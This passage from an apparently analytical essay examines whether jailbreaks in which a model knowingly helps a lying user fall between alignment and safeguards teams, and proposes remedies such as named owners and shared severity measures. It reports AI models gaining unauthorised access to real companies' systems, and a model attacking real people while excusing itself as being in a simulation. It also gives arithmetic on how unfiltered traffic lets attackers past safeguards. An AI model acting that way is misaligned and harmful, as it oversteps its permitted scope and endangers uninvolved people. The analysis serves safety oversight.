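| A model knowingly helps a user make a biological weapon | Fits the definition, but none of the eight pathways | Counts |
| A deceived model gives the same help | Doesn't fit the definition | Counts |
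| A model knowingly helps the fake tester | Fits the definition, but none of the eight pathways | Doesn't count |
| An employee gets a model to knowingly falsify safety research | Possibly counts, though the pathways mainly concern a model acting on its own | Doesn't count |

So the fake tester's model is misaligned by Anthropic's definition but adds to neither estimate. If a model knowingly helps with a biological weapon, that counts as a weapons risk, and it would count equally if the model had been fooled. thezvi finds it odd that cyber risks aren't among the core threat models, but adding them might not change how the fake tester's case is counted, because one break-in is far from a catastrophe.

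The scope limits that thezvi discusses are about time, and they don't bring jailbreaks back into the misalignment chapter's scope. The chapter covers present models, including an unreleased one called Model 2, and ways their misalignment could spread to later models. It doesn't try to forecast the risk from future models more generally.

The Risk Report is about catastrophes, and Anthropic reports cooperation with misuse elsewhere, so none of this makes the report defective. But its central argument gives little reassurance about knowing compliance. Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round oversight without being noticed, and a model doesn't need to hide anything to give in to a user who is lying.

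METR's outside review doesn't settle the question either. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but redacted nothing. In stating their scope, the reviewers describe this access but don't say whether jailbreaks count as misalignment. They also reviewed only the misalignment chapter, so they were poorly placed to notice something that falls between two chapters.

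### Whether audits and filters are enough

Alignment teams can reply that their audits already measure cooperation with misuse, as Petri does. This is largely true at Anthropic, where the dark-web shopping assistant, the computer-use tests and the fraud case study all came from alignment work. In each one, someone had asked the model to do something harmful.

But audits can miss a willingness to do harm that appears only in certain tasks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour,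 including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without going outside the permitted targets.

These incidents involved no jailbreak or malicious user, so they aren't examples of the gap. They do weaken the assumption that an audit would have found any serious willingness to cause harm. Filters couldn't help, because Anthropic had left its cyber safeguards off for the tests, as is standard.

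Safeguards teams reply instead that a filter prevents the harm whatever the model knows. This is true of any answer the filter blocks, and it's a good reason to build filters first. But the protection depends heavily on the filter running on all traffic. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful answers. If it runs on all traffic, 1% get through. If it runs on only 95% of traffic, and harmful requests are spread evenly, about 6% get through (1 − 0.95 × 0.99). An attacker who knew which traffic was unfiltered would succeed much more often.

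A safeguards team has a practical reason to care about the model's tendency to refuse, because it is the main protection in that unfiltered traffic. The contractor exchanges show that even a careful company can leave a filter off for most of a year, though not that anyone was harmed as a result.

No published account traces real harm to a jailbreak that neither of two teams took responsibility for. Such a gap would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, but the present evidence does not justify expensive remedies.

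### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to give each case a named owner. This is an inference from how the gap would open, not a developer's proposal. The owner would need the authority to ask for retraining as well as a new filter. Without it, the owner could only list failures that other people decline to fix. Making everyone responsible would not be a substitute for a named owner. thezvi recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety, and calls this "bonkers crazy", while agreeing that the people who build capabilities must also work on safety.

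Serious incidents already get this kind of joint treatment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It describes changes in both areas. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested, also helped write an alignment investigation of a separate incident. An ordinary jailbreak is much less likely to attract people from both teams, so assigning it an owner matters more.

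A shared measure would let the teams compare results. The simplest would extend Anthropic's proposed severity scale to record whether the model recognised the harm, though that addition is an inference and not part of the proposal. Accounts of real misuse could include the same information. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) uses speed, scale and depth to assess how much AI helped an attacker. These measures describe the attacker's gain, not the model's conduct.

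Companies would also need a common definition of misalignment, or the shared measure would mean something different at each one. thezvi proposes widening Anthropic's definition to refer to any developer's specification of its model, not only a constitution. OpenAI, for instance, could then apply it using its Model Spec.

The most demanding remedy is to require staff to check every successful jailbreak for signs that the model recognized the harm. This too is an inference. The rule would have to cover answers that a filter blocked as well as those that got through, because the blocked ones are most likely to be lost in the second step above.

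The work looks more manageable than it did a few years ago. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it ran a simple scan over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. A developer could review its jailbreaks the same way and send only the unclear cases to people. But automated searches can miss things, as Anthropic's first search, over about 141,000 transcripts, did when it overlooked a set that contained the fourth incident.

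Deciding what the model recognised is harder than finding the transcripts. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. They recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

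A reviewer who read only the written reasoning might therefore record an honest mistake when the model could have recognised the harm. Asking the model directly about the harm in a separate conversation is a useful second check, although the question may itself prompt the judgement, as with self-assessment. If the two checks disagree, the case should stay open rather than go to the team that the model's excuse suggests.

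Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Applying that advice to jailbreaks is again an inference, though a natural one. A model's written excuse for helping the fake tester shouldn't be enough to rule out an alignment failure. Staff could check a sample of jailbreaks this way, paying extra attention to the low-severity cases that both teams tend to skip.
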